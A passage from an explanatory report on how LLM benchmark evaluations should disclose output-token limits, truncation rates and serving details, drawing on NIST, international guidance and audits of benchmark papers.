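For someone who plans to run the model with a 32,000-token limit, 78.0% is the relevant score, while 79.2% is the better estimate of the model's ability. Testing more problems would be more useful than another rerun, because the six unfinished responses could add at most 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error.

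For an agent, the report also needs a line on the total budget, such as "Each attempt could use up to 10 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning but not the grader's tokens, and was limited to 200 steps and four hours. Of 70 failed attempts, 12 ran out of tokens and three ran out of time."

A table note has room for only the most important fields, for example: "Model X, high effort, 32,000-token limit on reasoning and answer, raised to 64,000 for the 20 of 500 responses cut off at the first limit; the six still unfinished (1.2%) count as wrong."

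### What existing guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and says it includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to consider readers without technical training too, because evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST's news page lists no final version.

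More recent guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, including CAISI and the UK's AISI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the effort setting with the results, recording the model version, provider and all relevant settings, and keeping full logs. The guidance was completed in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

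The Network's advice on settings and logs doesn't mention the output limit or the truncation rate. An evaluator could follow it and publish the effort setting, yet readers still couldn't tell whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The full logs would show this, but the Network only recommends keeping them. The document also leaves out tests of agents and of refusals, where a token budget can be hardest to interpret.

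The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more general requirement. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a flaw in the set-up. A developer probably can't demonstrate that for a reasoning model without checking how many responses were cut off.

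STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, covers how evaluators drew out a model's best performance. That description should include the token budget, since a tight budget can make a model fail tasks it could otherwise complete.

Older research checklists are less useful here because they were designed for experiments that train a model. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) say that the widely used ML Reproducibility Checklist covers random seeds, training settings and hardware. They conclude that it only partly covers an agent's run.

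*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) is more specific. It recommends that any benchmark presented as a test of reasoning require evaluators to report the maximum number of tokens or steps, the sampling settings and the tools available. It also encourages them to show accuracy at several budgets. But readers also need to know what share of responses reached the maximum, so Verma's third field is still necessary.

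### What published evaluations leave out

McFadyen and colleagues note that the benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro don't directly report a token budget and instead publish limits on time or the number of turns. If a run had no token limit, the report should say so. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the run was unlimited or the report left out the limit.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. They could not determine which score to cite from reading both reports and the benchmark's code. They then scored twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks on five kinds of disclosure, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The average was 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older, simpler ones. None of the eight agent benchmark papers disclosed the cost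 of running the models.

Only two of the twelve papers fully disclosed how they had run the models. A paper got half a point if it reported using "greedy decoding" (always picking the highest-scoring token) but left out details such as the software and the token limit for each task. The averages are rough, since one person scored each paper once and some decisions were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for not describing an agent set-up, although it had tested models without an agent. The sample is also too small and too old to show how well developers report their latest models.

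Papers often omit the software that runs a model, too. Verma describes a 2026 survey in which Pape and colleagues screened about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the serving engine. When Pape and colleagues ran the same reasoning model on five engines, its GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points. The attack success rate of a model with identical weights varied by 8.9 points.

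Pape and colleagues attribute these differences partly to default settings that an evaluator could correct and partly to small numerical differences. An engine may have a default output limit, but the 16.6 points could equally come from other defaults. With the engine's name and version, a reader can at least look up what its defaults were.

### Separating cut-offs from rising error rates

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that long reasoning fails when a model has to track an exact state through many operations, such as repeatedly rearranging a row of items. On one set of puzzles, GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed 10 operations and 34% of those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues call the number of operations at which accuracy falls to 50% the "deterministic horizon" and place it between 19 and 31.

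Their explanation is an error rate that rises with every step. The probability of getting through m steps without an error is at most:

P(m) = exp(−m × e − g × m(m + 1) / 2)

Here e is the initial error rate and g is its increase per step. With e at about 2% and g at 0.1 percentage points, values consistent with their figures for GPT-4o, the formula gives 77% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30. The close match is not independent confirmation, because they estimated the error rates from the curve of accuracy against puzzle depth.

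An output limit could produce a similar curve, since longer puzzles need longer responses. To separate the two effects, a reader needs the truncation rate at each number of operations. If the limit had cut off 20% of responses at 30 operations, and all of those had scored zero, accuracy among finished responses would have been 42.5% instead of 34%. The formula would then attribute failures caused by the limit to the model's growing error rate.

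Other results in the paper suggest that the limit was not the main cause. Even a puzzle at the upper end of the horizon needs only 31 operations, so the answer is short. Guo and colleagues also found that in failed responses, the states the model wrote down had drifted from the true ones. A limit can't explain such errors, just as it can't explain the early illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Training a model on solutions of the best length added only 0.9 points. If cut-offs had caused many failures and this training had shortened the responses, the gain should have been larger.

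Token limits are more likely to distort the comparison between models with and without tools. Models scored 76–94% with tools and 17–42% without them. Tools make the calculation more reliable, but they also reduce how much the model has to write, so some of the gap could come from fewer cut-offs.

The truncation rate matters even more for models with hidden reasoning, because the evaluator can't look for the first wrong state in the reasoning. The evaluator can still calculate the rate from the stop reasons and token counts that providers normally return.

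### Working back from an incomplete report

A reader can sometimes recover details of the token budget that a report leaves out. The published code may contain the limit, or at least identify the software and version that supplied a default. Published responses are better evidence, because the longest ones show the limit that actually applied. If many of them end at exactly 16,384 tokens, the provider probably enforced that limit, even if the configuration sets a different one.

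If a report gives the average length and the limit, a reader can calculate the highest possible truncation rate:

Truncation rate ≤ average length / output limit

The average number of tokens per response gives an upper bound on the share of responses that were cut off, because every cut-off response uses the whole limit. If the average is 8,000 tokens and the limit is 32,000, at most 25% of responses were cut off. The true rate is usually much lower, since finished responses use tokens too. The bound is most useful when the average is small compared with the limit. With an average of 600 tokens and the same limit, less than 2% of responses could have been cut off.

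If a report omits the average number of tokens per response, readers can estimate it from the cost. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions for $46 at $10 per million output tokens, and the input cost is negligible. The model generated about 4.6 million tokens, or 4,600 per question. Under a limit of 16,000 tokens, at most 29% of responses were cut off, because each cut-off response would have used all 16,000.

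Limits in steps or hours are harder to convert to tokens. To estimate typical token budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues ran their own agents and counted the tokens used by the time the published limit would have stopped them. They treat the results only as reference points, since a different model or scaffold would have used a different number of tokens in the same time.

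If none of this works, a reader can ask the evaluator for a count of stop reasons, or rerun a sample of the questions. A rerun is less reliable if the original model is no longer available. Without the count or a rerun, reading the score as performance under an unknown limit is safer than reading it as an estimate of ability.

### Cost, secrecy and changing services

Cost is a good reason not to rerun every evaluation at several budgets. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a reproduction of agent tests that cost $46,000 for 242 runs, or about $190 each. On the leaderboard it examines, the cost of a run varied by four orders of magnitude between configurations and benchmarks. A small organisation can't reasonably plot a full curve of score against budget for every expensive test.

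But this is not a reason to leave out the limit or the truncation rate, because the evaluator can get both from a run they have already paid for. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with limited resources should put first. The fields in the one-sentence table note are a sensible minimum, since they take minutes to compile and prevent the most serious misreadings.

When the reasoning is hidden, an evaluator cannot check it for loops or wrong steps, but can still report lengths if the provider returns token counts. If the provider does not return a separate count for reasoning, the evaluator should record it as "not available" rather than zero, which would suggest that the model had not reasoned.

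Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold reasoning lengths before a model is released than after. Competitors could use the lengths to learn something about the model's efficiency and running costs. After release, any customer can measure them from the token counts on their own requests. A developer who still wants to withhold the lengths can publish the truncation rate and the scoring rule, which reveal very little about how the model works.

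Providers can also change a service after an evaluation. The Network warns that they may offer the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that a provider can silently point an existing model name to a newer version. A later evaluator may therefore be unable to repeat the run exactly, but can use the reported date, provider and observed lengths to check whether the service now behaves differently. If the median response has grown from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens under the same settings, a limit that once cut off almost no responses may now be too low.
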